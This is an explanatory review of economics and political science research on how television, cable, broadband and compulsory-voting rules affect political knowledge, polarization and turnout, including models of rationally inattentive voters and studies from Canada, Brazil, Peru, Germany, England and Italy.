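According to 190researchblog's *National Content, Local Consequences*, a summary of the version of the study published in 2026, public television lowered turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with having no television. In districts with private television, turnout did not change. Politicians seem to have adjusted to this, as Members of Parliament from districts with public television talked less about local matters in their speeches and voted with their party more often.

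Transmitters went up first near Canada's economic centres, which could have distorted these results. Bühler and Dickens therefore shuffled the transmitters' opening dates 500 times and calculated each district's average signal across the shuffles. They then compared districts whose actual signal was stronger than this average with districts whose signal was weaker, since the gap between actual and average signal was largely due to luck.

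The Canadian study is the clearest evidence that content matters, because the medium and the amount of entertainment were the same in both kinds of district. It also counts against the idea that entertainment alone kept Americans from voting, since Canadians with a private station had just as many comedies to watch and kept voting.

It is less clear why national public television lowered turnout in Canada but raised it in Norway. The electoral systems may partly explain the difference. Canadians elect one member of Parliament per district, and a national bulletin can't cover the candidates in every district. Norwegians choose between party lists in parliamentary elections, so news about the national parties covers much of what they need to know.

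### Whether knowledge gaps have widened

If more choice widens knowledge gaps everywhere, the spread of the internet should have made political knowledge less equal in most democracies. Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen looked for this in surveys from 18 established democracies between 1996 and 2015 (*Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, 2021). Over that period, daily internet use in these countries rose from 7% to more than 80% of people.

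Their main test of knowledge was how closely people's placements of the largest parties on a left-right scale matched experts' placements. They measured inequality in knowledge with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone knows the same amount and 1 if one person has all the knowledge.

Inequality in political knowledge did not rise in most countries, and it was no higher when more people had the internet or broadband. It fell in France and Germany, where the least informed fifth of citizens became better informed, and rose slightly in Australia, Israel, Denmark and the United States. Education did not become a better predictor of knowledge. Interest in politics is closer than education to what Prior had in mind, but the international surveys lacked a consistent question about it. Norwegian election surveys from 1997 to 2017 included one, and the knowledge gap between interested and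 uninterested people did not systematically widen there either.

The United States fits Prior's argument best, because its least informed fifth became considerably worse at placing the parties. But a short quiz on political facts showed no growing gap between more and less educated Americans. Haugsgjerd and colleagues suggest that as hostility between the parties grew, Americans may have come to see them as more extreme than experts did. This would lower their scores on placing the parties even if they followed the news as closely as before.

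They also suggest several reasons why greater choice had so little effect elsewhere. Nobody can search every channel and site for their favourite kind of programme, so people settle on a few, and different social groups often settle on the same ones. People who are not looking for news still come across it when acquaintances share it on social media. Watching more films also does not necessarily mean watching less news.

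This is strong evidence against a general widening of knowledge gaps, but it does not refute Prior's account of how individuals respond to choice. The surveys did not record which media people used, and many other changes over those 20 years could have narrowed the gap. Someone who learned long ago which party is on the left may also remember it after they stop following the news, although the factual quizzes gave broadly similar results. The period also limits the evidence, because for much of it the internet offered mostly text and low-quality video, which competed poorly with television. Today a news bulletin competes with almost any film or series a viewer might want.

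A knowledge gap can also widen without anyone becoming less informed. When Tichenor, Donohue and Olien proposed the idea in 1970, they expected people of higher social status to learn faster as the supply of information grew, but they did not expect everyone else to know less than before. Suppose the least informed fifth of voters can answer three questions out of ten and the best informed fifth can answer seven. If a new medium raises these scores to four and nine, both groups know more, but the gap between them grows from four questions to five.

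Fraile and Iyengar found that how much people learn about politics from the news depends on the source. In 27 European countries, people who read broadsheet newspapers or watched public broadcasters' news knew more about politics, even after allowing for the kind of people who choose these sources. But only broadsheets narrowed the knowledge gap between apathetic and attentive people, because apathetic people who read them caught up. Broadsheets can do little for apathetic people who never read them, though, and a public channel may be better at reaching those people.

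Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues (2026), in *News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries*, cite research suggesting that a growing share of people seldom or never follow the news. Five years earlier, Haugsgjerd and colleagues had found the evidence for this trend inconclusive. In the 2026 paper's own survey, people who used traditional news media, particularly public broadcasters, tended to know more about politics. People who got their news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less and held more false beliefs. These are correlations, so people may know less because they replaced the evening news with social media, or they may have switched because they were never very interested in the news.

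## The view that cheaper information polarizes voters

Prior's argument implies that an electorate can become more partisan without anyone changing their mind. In the earlier example of a town that gets cable, news fans rose from 42% to 51% of the people who voted. Campante and Hojman (2010) note in *Media and Polarization* that Prior expected such shifts to polarize politics, because people who like news tend to be less moderate.

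A stronger claim is that cheap information makes voters' own opinions more extreme. The usual argument is that people are biased and use abundant news to confirm what they already believe. But some economists have shown that cheap information could polarize even unbiased voters.

### Biased readers

When most Americans watched one of three similar newscasts, conservatives and liberals saw much the same news. Cable and the internet let them choose news that suits their views, a habit known as selective exposure. Campante and Hojman found some sign of this habit among cable news viewers. Those with strong views were less likely than moderates to watch both Fox News, which leans right, and MSNBC, which leans left, though the difference was only weakly significant.

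Selective exposure polarizes people mainly when they fail to allow for it. Someone who knows that their newspaper prints only bad news about the other party should learn little from one more bad story. But people may count the same evidence several times. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a minister took a bribe, then sees a report that is twice as likely to appear if the minister did. The reader's estimate should rise to 67%. If four other outlets repeat the report and the reader treats all five as independent, the estimate rises to 97%. *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) cites work by Ortoleva and Snowberg suggesting that heavy news users make this mistake and become overconfident and extreme.

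People may also look for faults in evidence they dislike and accept evidence they like, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Even balanced news can then polarize people. If two opponents each read five articles for their side and five against, and each dismisses four of the unwelcome ones, both will think the evidence is five to one in their favour. Showing people the other side's news should therefore reduce polarization if selective exposure is the cause, but it may not if motivated reasoning is.

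Bias can also explain affective polarization, which is growing dislike of the other party. Someone who reads every day about that party's most foolish politicians may feel colder towards it. The economists' models of unbiased voters deal only with policy views, so even if they are right, they don't explain this dislike.

### How unbiased voters can form two camps

Vaeth (2025), in *Rational Voter Learning, Issue Alignment, and Polarization*, models voters who know where two parties stand but are unsure where they stand themselves. They may not know whether they would lose their job because of a tariff, or how much growth they would give up for more equality. They can find out by reading or thinking, but this takes effort, so they choose how much to learn and about what. This is a model of rational inattention.

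All voters start with the same beliefs. A voter's loss from a policy grows with the square of the policy's distance from their true position. A voter who is still unsure of that position therefore votes as if it were the average of all the positions they might hold. A survey would also measure this average, which can be called the voter's perceived position.

Vaeth leaves Downs's problem unsolved and assumes that people want to vote for the right party, out of duty or for their own satisfaction.

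Suppose one party is left-wing on the economy and liberal on social issues, and the other is right-wing and conservative. A voter who leans left on the economy and conservative on social issues needs to know only which party is closer on the two issues combined. Learning anything else takes effort and cannot change their vote. All voters therefore learn only where they fall on the line that joins the two parties' platforms.

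This makes unrelated opinions become correlated. If voters' true positions on the two issues are independent, about half of them lean left on one issue and right on the other. After learning, all voters see themselves as either left-wing and liberal or right-wing and conservative, so knowing someone's view on tax is enough to predict their view on abortion.

Voters also have no reason to learn how much closer one party is than the other. A single answer, "left" or "right", is enough, because a more detailed answer would take more effort to get and lead to the same vote.

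To see why this produces two clusters, suppose that voters' true positions follow a normal distribution centred midway between the parties, and that each voter learns only which side of the midpoint they are on. The average position of voters on the right is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from the centre, so that is their best guess of their own position. Half the voters will therefore place themselves 0.8 standard deviations to the right, and the other half 0.8 to the left. About 38% of voters are within half a standard deviation of the centre, but none of them will place themselves there.

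When information is expensive, voters settle for a less reliable answer. If the answer is correct only 75% of the time, regardless of the voter's true position, someone who gets the answer "right" should place themselves at 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.4 standard deviations to the right of the centre. A perfectly reliable answer would move the clusters from 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations from the centre. It would also make voters' estimates of their own positions more accurate on average, so in this model much of the earlier moderation came from uncertainty.

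### Why parties move apart

Vaeth assumes that parties want both to win votes and to carry out the policies they prefer. Moving to the centre wins over voters who are nearly indifferent between the parties, since a small change in a platform can tip them. When information gets cheaper, voters learn more and fewer of them remain nearly indifferent. Each party can then move towards its preferred policies without losing as many votes. As the parties move apart, the choice between them matters more, so voters learn still more.

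The proof of this result restricts voters to a kind of learning that spreads their perceived positions out in a bell curve, without forming two clusters. In another version of the model, parties choose their platforms before voters learn, and both results appear together. If each party's preferred policy is one standard deviation from the centre, and κ is the cost of information, then over a range of costs below 1 there is an equilibrium in which

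distance of each platform from the centre = 1 − κ

distance of each cluster of voters from the centre = (1 − κ)/κ

At an information cost of 0.8, the parties' platforms are 0.2 standard deviations from the centre and the voters are 0.25 from it. If the cost falls to 0.6, the platforms move out to 0.4 and the voters to 0.67. At a cost of 1 or more, nobody learns anything and both parties adopt the central policy.

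The parties move apart here for a slightly different reason. Voters who find information hard to get tend to favour the more moderate party, because voting for it by mistake usually does them less harm. Moderation therefore wins a party extra votes, but fewer of them when information is easier to get.

Voters can end up worse off, however well each person chooses between the two platforms, because the whole country gets the same policy. The average voter's loss from having a policy away from the centre grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the platforms' distance from 0.2 to 0.4 quadruples that loss. No voter can prevent this by learning less, because one person's learning doesn't affect the parties. Vaeth's welfare result concerns only policy and leaves out any satisfaction people get from casting a better-informed vote.

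The evidence for a single axis is fairly good. Vaeth cites studies in which one left-right scale predicts about 80% of Americans' answers to two-option survey questions, and extra dimensions add little. But voters' answers would also fit one scale if they copied their party's positions. Vaeth considers the evidence for two clusters unsettled. Most studies that estimate voters' positions find a single peak in the middle, although inattentive respondents who answer at random can look like centrists. When one team screened out these respondents, the two clusters became clearer in most years.

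### What the result depends on

With more than two parties, unbiased voters need not divide into two camps. Vaeth shows that with k parties, perceived positions can vary along as many as k − 1 dimensions, so three parties allow for two dimensions. This fits research on Western Europe, where political scientists often need two dimensions to describe voters and parties. However, Vaeth knows of no systematic evidence that the number of dimensions rises with the number of parties.

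The clusters also depend on voters wanting to know only which party is closer. Voters who expect late news about a candidate's competence look for more detail, because how strongly they lean determines how bad the news would have to be to change their vote. Perceived positions stay on one line, but Vaeth can guarantee something close to two clusters only if late news matters little.

People also learn about politics for reasons other than voting. A farmer who reads about tariffs to decide what to plant will learn much more than which party is closer to their own views. The model therefore fits people who study politics mainly to decide how to vote, and if Downs was right, there are few of them.

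Other models reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that unbiased people who receive the same public information can become both more extreme and more consistent across issues, though stronger forms of polarization cannot arise this way. In *Voter polarization and extremism* (Eguia and Hu, 2024), processing detail takes voters effort, and a majority become extreme even though everyone began by preferring a moderate policy and the evidence supports that policy. If this effort is the main problem, explanations that make detail easier to absorb might reduce polarization.

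Dorst objects in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that standard models of rational belief cannot explain why opinions change in predictable ways. Under these models, someone who expects to become more conservative after moving to a small town should already have adjusted their opinions for what they expect to learn there. Yet people sort themselves into like-minded groups, and their opinions often shift in the predictable direction. The voters in Vaeth's model avoid this problem because they all start at the centre and cannot tell which way they will move, but many real voters could make a good guess.

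### When voters study the candidates

Cheaper information can have the opposite effect on parties if voters know what they want but are unsure what the candidates will do. Matějka and Tabellini study this case. In a simplified form of their model, each voter's attention to a policy is

attention = 1 − (cost of attention ÷ stakes)

A voter's attention here is the share of their uncertainty about the policy that they remove, and it never falls below a small minimum. The stakes are higher when the policy is harder to predict and when a small change in it would matter more to the voter. They are usually highest for people with extreme views, because the likely policy is far from what they want.

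Candidates have more reason to please voters who will notice. Suppose the stakes are 2 for moderates and 10 for extremists. If attention costs 1, moderates remove 50% of their uncertainty and extremists remove 90%, so each extremist has 1.8 times as much influence as a moderate. If the cost falls to 0.2 for everyone, the figures are 90% and 98%, and the extremists' advantage almost disappears. If it falls to 0.2 only for extremists, each extremist has nearly twice as much influence as a moderate.

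Matějka and Tabellini report a similar pattern in an earlier version of their model, where candidates had their own policy preferences. The candidates' policies moved closer together when the cost of attention fell equally for all voters, but further apart when it fell only for extreme voters.

The two models reach different conclusions because voters become more responsive to a candidate's promises when they learn about the candidate, but can become less responsive when they learn about themselves. In Vaeth's model, voters cannot learn about both together, so the model cannot show which effect would be larger. Matějka and Tabellini's account seems more plausible for primaries and local races, where voters may know little about the candidates, and Vaeth's for cases where well-known parties disagree about an unfamiliar issue.

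In US surveys from 2012 and 2016, Matějka and Tabellini found that people with extreme views on government spending, globalization or civil rights reported paying more attention to politics than others, by 5% to 17% of the average level. Both models fit this finding, but Matějka and Tabellini suggest a different explanation, that extreme views give people more reason to pay attention. In Vaeth's model, paying attention makes people more extreme, and in Ortoleva and Snowberg's account it makes them overconfident. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

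Matějka and Tabellini also warn that if people can easily follow only the taxes and benefits that affect their own group, candidates will promise more of those benefits and spend too little on things that help everyone. A farmer, for example, might track every change to farm subsidies and ignore the roads budget. Such narrow information could therefore make politics worse even if the candidates' policies were identical.

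### Easier access and greater variety

A new medium can make political content easier to get or offer a wider range of opinions. Campante and Hojman argue that in a system like that of the United States, easier access reduces polarization and greater variety increases it.

In one model, some people vote whatever the parties offer, and the rest vote only if they see a big difference between the parties. The people who stay at home are therefore mostly moderates. Easier access to the media makes more people interested enough to vote, which brings in moderates and gives both parties a reason to move to the centre. Under proportional representation, parties move away from the centre instead, because having fewer reluctant voters to attract gives them more freedom to pursue the policies they prefer, and this outweighs the effect of the new moderates.

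A wider variety of media affects polarization by changing people's opinions. Campante and Hojman assume that people choose media close to their own views and that their views then move towards those of the media they watch. Suppose the available channels range from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and that viewers end up halfway between their original view and the channel they watch. Someone who starts at 3 chooses the channel at 1 and ends up at 2. If a new channel opens at 3, this person switches to it and stays at 3. A moderate can mix channels from both sides and keep the same view with or without the new channel. In this model, extreme channels remove a moderating influence but do not make anyone more extreme than they were to begin with.

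Turnout helps distinguish the effects of easier access and less variety. Both should lower polarization, but easier access should raise turnout, while less variety should lower it because people have less reason to vote when the parties are alike.

Early American television was easy to use and offered little variety. In *Media and Polarization* (2013), Campante and Hojman compared counties that got it early with counties that got it late, much as Gentzkow did, and concluded that television made members of Congress less extreme. Since turnout also fell, they think television worked mainly by narrowing the range of opinion. Radio was also associated with lower polarization, but turnout rose, which suggests that radio brought new people into politics. The evidence on radio is weaker, and in the study's earlier 2010 version the link appeared only for stations in a national network. That suggests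 a narrower range of opinion mattered for radio too.

The model mostly leaves out Prior's distinction between news and entertainment. On its own, it implies that cable should raise turnout by giving people more varied opinions and parties that differ more. In Norway, turnout in municipal elections fell where cable spread, so the extra entertainment may have mattered more than the extra variety.

### What each argument predicts

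The arguments imply different things about cable, broadband and AI advisers, meaning chatbots that voters ask about candidates or policies.

| Argument | Cable | Broadband | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased readers | Viewers of partisan channels come to dislike the other party more. | Polarization grows most among people who choose sites they agree with. | Advisers that agree with their users polarize them more than neutral ones do. |
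| Vaeth | Even balanced news makes opinions on unrelated issues line up. | Voters and parties move apart even if nobody reads biased news. | An accurate, neutral adviser can polarize users by telling them only which party is closer. |
| Matějka and Tabellini | Candidates move apart if cable makes politics easier to follow mainly for people with extreme views. | Candidates move closer together if information gets cheaper for everyone. | Users ask about their own taxes and benefits, so candidates promise more favours to narrow groups. |
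| Campante and Hojman | More varied channels raise both polarization and turnout. | Easier access brings in moderates, while greater variety spreads opinions out. | One dominant adviser narrows the range of opinion, and many slanted ones widen it. |

Cable news and social media feeds change the slant of what people see as well as its cost, so they are better tests of the bias argument than of Vaeth's. Researchers could separate the effects of slant and cost by randomly assigning voters to a neutral AI chatbot that names only the closest party or to one that explains where they stand on each issue. If Vaeth is right, the first group should end up with more extreme and more uniform views than the second, even though the chatbot favoured neither side.

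## The view that voters lack a motive to learn, not the means

Many people do not know political facts that take almost no effort to find out. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes figures from the 1990s showing that about 94% of American adults knew that a president's term lasts four years, but only 30% knew that a House member's lasts two. The two facts are equally easy to look up, so the effort of finding them can't explain the difference.

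Downs argued that one vote is worth too little to justify any study. Other writers agree that cheaper information would change little, but for different reasons. Some think voters already know enough, others that voters prefer to keep their mistaken beliefs, and others that people follow politics mainly for fun.

### Voting by cues

In the 1990s, the political scientists Samuel Popkin, Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that people can vote sensibly without knowing many facts. A nurse who knows only that her union supports a ballot measure on hospital staffing may vote the same way she would after reading the whole text. Unlike Downs's voters, who might change their minds if they learned more, voters with good cues like this one might score higher on political quizzes but still vote the same way.

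However, Gibbons cites work by Richard Lau and David Redlawsk showing that cues can mislead the people who rely on them. Caplan adds that voters often don't know which party less prominent politicians belong to, though many ballots print it.

A related argument is that ignorance matters little because voters' mistakes cancel out. Suppose that 100,000 of a million voters are well informed and the rest toss a coin. If the informed voters split 51 to 49, the candidate they prefer gains a lead of 2,000 votes. The other voters will usually split too evenly to overturn that lead, so this candidate wins about 98% of the time.

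The argument fails if uninformed voters tend to make the same mistake. If they favour the worse candidate by 53 to 47, that candidate leads among them by 54,000 votes, and the better one needs more than 77% of the informed vote to win. Caplan thinks people do tend to make the same mistakes about economics. He relies on a 1996 survey of 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans, in which the two groups' answers differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. For example, 89% of the economists attributed that year's jump in oil prices to supply and demand, compared with 26% of the public. Economists' higher incomes and their politics did not explain the gap.

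### Comfortable mistakes

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan argues that people hold some beliefs because they enjoy them. A nationalist may like to think that foreign goods are junk, and many people like to think that they are right. Acting on such beliefs in private life can hurt the believer, so people drop them when they have to. In politics the harm to the believer is tiny. Backing the wrong side would cost the voter in the earlier example, who had $10,000 at stake, a tenth of a cent on average, so any belief that gives that voter more than a tenth of a cent's worth of pleasure is worth keeping.

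Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". In Downs's account voters get tired of looking for the truth, while Caplan thinks they avoid it. This difference should affect the kind of mistakes people make. Someone who hasn't studied trade policy should be unsure about it, but Caplan (2001) points out in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality* that political beliefs are often biased and held with great certainty.

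His theory also implies that people will become more sensible when their mistakes harm them more. He says his students get angry when he teaches that high wages can cause unemployment, yet they don't ask for a million dollars a year when they apply for jobs. He thinks people who are "sure" of a political prediction often moderate it when someone offers them a bet. He admits that such examples don't prove his theory. A student can believe that a higher minimum wage is harmless and still know that no employer will pay a beginner a million dollars a year.

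In Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman recalls a conference where economists wondered why rich countries kept giving foreign aid that the economists thought harmful. They suggested various bad motives, such as people supporting aid because it makes them feel good. Friedman asks whether ignorance is enough to explain such mistakes. A simpler explanation than bad motives is that people have never come across the economists' arguments.

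Ignorance might even explain why the mistakes tend to go in one direction. A factory closing because of imports makes the local news, while a small fall in the price of shirts does not, so people who know little about trade could overestimate its harm even if that belief gives them no comfort. The survey of economists and the public therefore doesn't show that voters are avoiding the truth.

Stephen Bennett and Friedman also object, in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* (2008), that Caplan portrays voters as knowingly choosing bad policies. This reading of Caplan seems too strong, because he says that people need not work out the truth before rejecting it. They can believe whatever feels best and check only when a mistake might hurt them.

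### Politics as a hobby

The legal scholar Ilya Somin compares people who follow politics closely to sports fans. Fans learn a lot about their team even though they cannot affect the score, and they are poor judges of whether the referee was fair. Downs accepted that some people enjoy political information for its own sake, but he treated them as one exception among several. If Somin is right, these people make up much of the informed public.

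Political fans may learn little that helps them vote. Someone who studied politics to vote well would spend time on close and local races, where a single vote counts for more, while a fan would follow the most exciting contest, even if the result in their own state was certain. Fans may also avoid unwelcome news. Gibbons cites experiments by Frimer, Skitka and Motyl in which people gave up a chance to win money to avoid reading views they disagreed with. Caplan's theory would explain this finding just as well, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid political reading only because it takes effort.

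Cheaper information should then go mostly to people who already like politics, which is roughly what Prior found when cable and the internet arrived.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by paying people for correct answers about a policy and giving only some of them a day to read up. If Downs is right, money alone should do little, because people can't report facts they never learned, while money and time together should raise scores and change some votes. If cues work well, scores should rise but votes should stay the same. If Caplan is right, money alone should make answers less biased, because people would have a reason to be careful. Hobbyists will keep reading after the payments stop, so they are easiest to identify then.

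### Whether people choose to be ignorant

Philosophers and political theorists also disagree about whether political ignorance is a choice. Friedman and several other critics of Downs argue that most people have never thought about the odds of casting the deciding vote, so the odds can't be their reason for not reading about politics. Most people who don't register to vote, for instance, don't say it's because their vote won't matter. The critics call this "radical ignorance", meaning that people don't know what information they are missing and so never decide to go without it.

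Caplan thinks that people understand, on some level, the odds that a single vote will matter. He guesses that a tax of a couple of hundred dollars on voting would cut turnout in a US presidential election from 50% to 5%, which would be strange if people believed that every vote mattered. But someone who had never thought about the odds might also refuse to pay $200 to do a civic duty.

Gibbons tries to reconcile the two accounts. He argues that ignorance can be rational if people simply prefer to spend their time on other things, and that they may respond to incentives without being aware of it. He suspects that Downs's account works better for basic facts and the critics' account for obscure ones. Someone who hears colleagues discussing a candidate's economic plan and doesn't look it up has, in a sense, chosen not to know about it. But most people can't have chosen to ignore academic debates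 on property rights, because they have never heard of them.

This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the theory harder to test. If ignorance counts as rational whenever it saves effort, even unconsciously, almost any ignorance will qualify.

The dispute matters because making information easier to get does not help people who don't know it exists. Some of the critics conclude that incentives cannot overcome radical ignorance. Gibbons replies that paying people to pass a civics test could work even on the radically ignorant, since they would see from the offer that there is something worth learning. He accepts that some people would not bother for any realistic sum. He is less hopeful about complicated questions, such as what a reform will do to the economy, because even a large reward does not ensure that people can answer them.

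### What happens when people have to vote

If people study politics in order to vote well, making them vote should lead them to study more. This can be tested in Brazil, where voting is optional at 16 and 17 and compulsory for literate adults from 18 to 69. For *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, de Leon and Rizzi (2013) surveyed 5,562 students in São Paulo in the week after the first round of the 2010 presidential election. They compared students who had recently turned 18 with those who were not quite 18, two groups that should otherwise be much alike.

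Turnout among Brazilian students jumped by 15 to 27 percentage points at age 18, when voting becomes compulsory, but their scores on a political quiz did not. The students who had to vote also didn't read more political news, follow the campaign more closely online or talk about politics more with friends and parents. In one version of the analysis, they watched one or two more campaign broadcasts, which took no effort to find because Brazilian channels must show them at prime time.

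These results fit Downs's argument well, since a compulsory vote is no more likely to decide the election than a voluntary one. But de Leon and Rizzi cite a laboratory study in which people were more likely to buy information when they had to vote. Such laboratory elections had only three to seven voters, so each vote had a real chance of deciding the result.

The Brazilian evidence is weaker than it looks. Voters scored about 7 points out of 100 higher on the quiz than non-voters. The estimated effect of being made to vote on scores was close to zero, but the plausible range ran from about −9 to +10 points, so voting could account for the whole gap. A direct comparison of students under and over 18 was more precise and also found no significant effect.

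However, an earlier draft by de Leon and Rizzi (2012), *The Consequences of Being Forced to Vote*, reported that compulsory voting made people considerably better informed and more polarized. *Compulsory Voting and TV News Consumption* (Bruce and Costa Lima, 2015) used a national survey and found that young Brazilians watched more television news once they had to vote. Compulsory voting may therefore lead people to take in a little more of the information that is easiest to get, without making them noticeably more knowledgeable.

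### What happens when people can afford not to vote

In 2006 Peru cut its fine for not voting from 144 soles (about $50) to 72, 36 or 18, depending on how poor the voter's district was. The news media barely reported the change, and four years later the average person in one survey still thought the fine was about 122 soles. León (2013), in *Turnout, Political Preferences and Information*, used this ignorance in an experiment with 2,275 people around Lima. Before the 2010 local elections, interviewers told a randomly chosen group the current fine and reminded the others only that a fine existed. After the elections, they asked to see people's identity cards, which carry an official stamp if the holder has voted.

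Learning about the lower fine reduced turnout by 2.7 percentage points in better-off districts and by 5.2 points in poor ones. León left out the poorest districts, where the comparison group had also found out about the cut. The people who stopped voting were mostly centrists, those with little interest in politics and those who could name few of the candidates. People who could name all the candidates voted just as often as before.

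People who stopped voting because of the lower fine did not learn less about politics than those who kept voting, so they had probably not been learning about it in order to vote. León warns that only about 30 days passed between the two interviews, and habits may take longer to change.

Gonzales, León-Ciliotta and Martínez (2018) later studied the fines across the whole country and found that 86% of the extra votes produced by a larger fine were blank or invalid. Some of these may have been protest votes, but the result suggests that a fine can bring people to the polls without giving them a reason to choose between the candidates. If so, making information easier to get would not give them that reason either.

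The national effect on turnout was also much smaller. According to GlobalDev's summary of the study, cutting the fine by 10 soles lowered turnout by half a percentage point, while León's estimate implies a drop of about 1.6 points. The researchers think much of the difference arose because many voters never heard about the cut.

A purely economic account of ignorance has trouble explaining this. In the poorest districts, someone who preferred not to vote could save about $44 by learning the news, far more than a vote is worth in Downs's account. Many people still didn't look it up, probably because they didn't know there was anything new to learn.

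### When people act on what they are told

People often act on information once they have it, which is the strongest objection to the view that motive is what matters. León's participants did so when they heard about the fine, but they had money at stake. Others have responded to facts that could benefit them only through politics. In India, turnout rose when Banerjee and colleagues gave voters information about candidates' qualifications and legislators' records. De Leon and Rizzi cite this experiment and Lassen's Copenhagen study, and conclude that giving people information does far more to involve them in politics than forcing them to vote.

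Information can also discourage people from voting. In a field experiment in Mexico, Chong, Karlan and colleagues found that evidence of corruption reduced turnout and support for both the incumbent's party and the challengers (*Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?*).

The Mexican voters had evidently not learned everything they cared about from their existing cues. They were also not so attached to their beliefs that they ignored bad news, although people may reconsider a mayor's honesty more easily than a lifelong view on trade or immigration.

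But in both experiments, the researchers gave the information to people who had not asked for it. This removed both the effort of searching and the need to want the information, so the experiments can't show what would happen if the same facts were merely easier to find. The experiment in China mentioned earlier did separate the two, and encouragement rather than free access got people reading. At least some people who don't seek out political information will therefore use it once something prompts them to start.

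## What broadband and mobile internet did to turnout and polarization

Economists have found that broadband lowered turnout in some countries and raised it in others, while in Italy it lowered turnout at first and later raised it. Yet broadband made political information easier to get in much the same way wherever it arrived. In the UK, the share of households with a connection rose from 6% in 2003 to 74% in 2011, and anyone in those households could look up a candidate in seconds. The mixed effects on turnout suggest that the difficulty of getting information was not the main thing keeping people from voting.

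### Where turnout fell

Germany's first broadband ran over the copper wires of the telephone network. The signal weakens with distance and usually fails beyond about 4,200 metres from the local telephone exchange. West Germany laid out the network in the 1960s, when the length of the wire made no difference to a phone call, so planners did not choose the exchange sites with the internet in mind. *E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) compares small neighbouring municipalities that shared an exchange, some within the 4,200-metre limit and others beyond it.

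They measured how turnout changed between the elections of 1995–99, before broadband, and those of 2004–08. Going from no access to full access lowered turnout by about 3.6 percentage points. They then looked only at municipalities beyond the limit, comparing those that could switch to a closer exchange with those that could not, and found a drop of 3.4 points. These estimates imply that broadband caused more than a third of the fall in turnout in these places. Turnout had followed similar trends in both groups during the 1990s, which makes it more likely that broadband was responsible.

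Most of the fall in turnout came in federal and state elections, where the estimates were 4.3 and 5 percentage points. The estimates for local elections were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Falck and colleagues think this is because broadband drew people away from television, which Germans rely on mainly for national news. In a household survey, broadband subscribers watched less television than they would have without it. Newspaper circulation showed no clear fall. Subscribers also spent about 80 minutes more on entertainment on Sundays, when Germans usually vote. These two survey results are much less certain than the turnout results, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

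A different accident limited broadband access in East Germany. After reunification, the state telephone company gave some areas modern fibre-optic lines that later proved incompatible with the standard type of broadband. Falck and colleagues found no significant effect on turnout there, but their margin of error was about eight points either way, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in West Germany.

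Rain damages cables and causes faults, which makes broadband more expensive to provide and less attractive to buy. In *Internet and Politics*, Gavazza, Nardotto and Valletti (2019) therefore used the previous year's rainfall as an instrumental variable for broadband take-up, comparing wards within the same local authority in England's local elections of 2006–10. They calculate that each extra percentage point of households with broadband lowered turnout by about 0.21 points, as a share of registered voters. This is the average effect over a rise from no broadband to universal broadband. For a single extra point in a ward with typical turnout, their model implies a loss closer to 0.3 points.

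The estimated loss was about three times as large in wards with few graduates as in wards with many, and more than four times as large in wards with younger populations as in wards with older ones. These estimates are imprecise, so the true differences could be much smaller. They also describe places rather than people, although survey evidence is consistent with the same pattern among individuals, since younger and less educated people were less likely to use the internet for news.

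The English estimate is surprisingly large. If each percentage-point increase in the share of households with broadband lowered turnout by 0.21 points, the growth in UK connections between 2003 and 2011 would have lowered it by about 14 points, in elections where average turnout was only 43%. Differences in rainfall within a local authority usually shifted the broadband share by only a couple of points, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of such a large increase.

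Gavazza and colleagues also checked whether broadband seemed to affect elections in the late 1990s, before it existed. The effect was not statistically significant, but it was about 70% as large as the main estimate and had a wide margin of error, so the check cannot rule out that turnout was already lower in wards where broadband would later spread more easily. They did get similar results from two other sources of variation, distances within the telephone network and the characteristics of neighbouring markets. Broadband probably lowered turnout in English local elections, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

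Local authorities seem to have responded by spending less. For each extra percentage point of households with broadband, spending per head was at least 0.26% lower, and housing and social services appear to have lost the most. Gavazza and colleagues regard this evidence as less conclusive than their turnout results. If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what Strömberg found for radio, which brought more relief money to counties where more people listened.

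### Where turnout recovered or rose

Italian broadband also depended on the old telephone network, which made some municipalities cheaper to connect than others. Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018), in *Politics 2.0*, used these differences to study broadband's effects across municipalities from 1996 to 2013. Broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections until 2008, after which the effect essentially reversed.

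Even while broadband was lowering turnout, places with better access had more political participation of other kinds, such as local protest groups that organised online. After 2008 these groups came together in the Five Star Movement, a new party that could win over people who had stopped voting. Campante and colleagues conclude that the effect of the internet changes as new political actors learn to use it. If they are right, researchers who had stopped in 2008 would have measured broadband's effect up to then correctly but wrongly predicted its later effect.

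From 2011 to early 2014, a public programme in the northern Italian province of Trento brought faster broadband to rural areas that private companies had not upgraded. Poy and Schüller (2016), in *Internet and Voting in the Web 2.0 Era*, compared turnout in 159 municipalities in the national elections of 2008 and 2013. Average turnout fell by 5.5 percentage points between the two elections, to 79% of eligible voters. The drop was about 3.3 points smaller in municipalities that had had the faster service for at least 18 months than in those still waiting for it.

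A simpler comparison of municipalities with and without the service found a positive but statistically insignificant effect. The delay is plausible, since households had to subscribe and get used to being online. Most of these places already had some kind of broadband, but *Internet and voting in the social media era* (2020), a later version of the study, reports that the programme worked mainly by bringing in new users rather than by speeding up existing users' connections. It also presents evidence that social media was a major reason for the effect on turnout.

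Evidence from Trento supports the timing of the Italian reversal better than the explanation for it. Poy and Schüller found no sign that faster broadband helped the Five Star Movement there, so something other than the party must have brought those voters to the polls.

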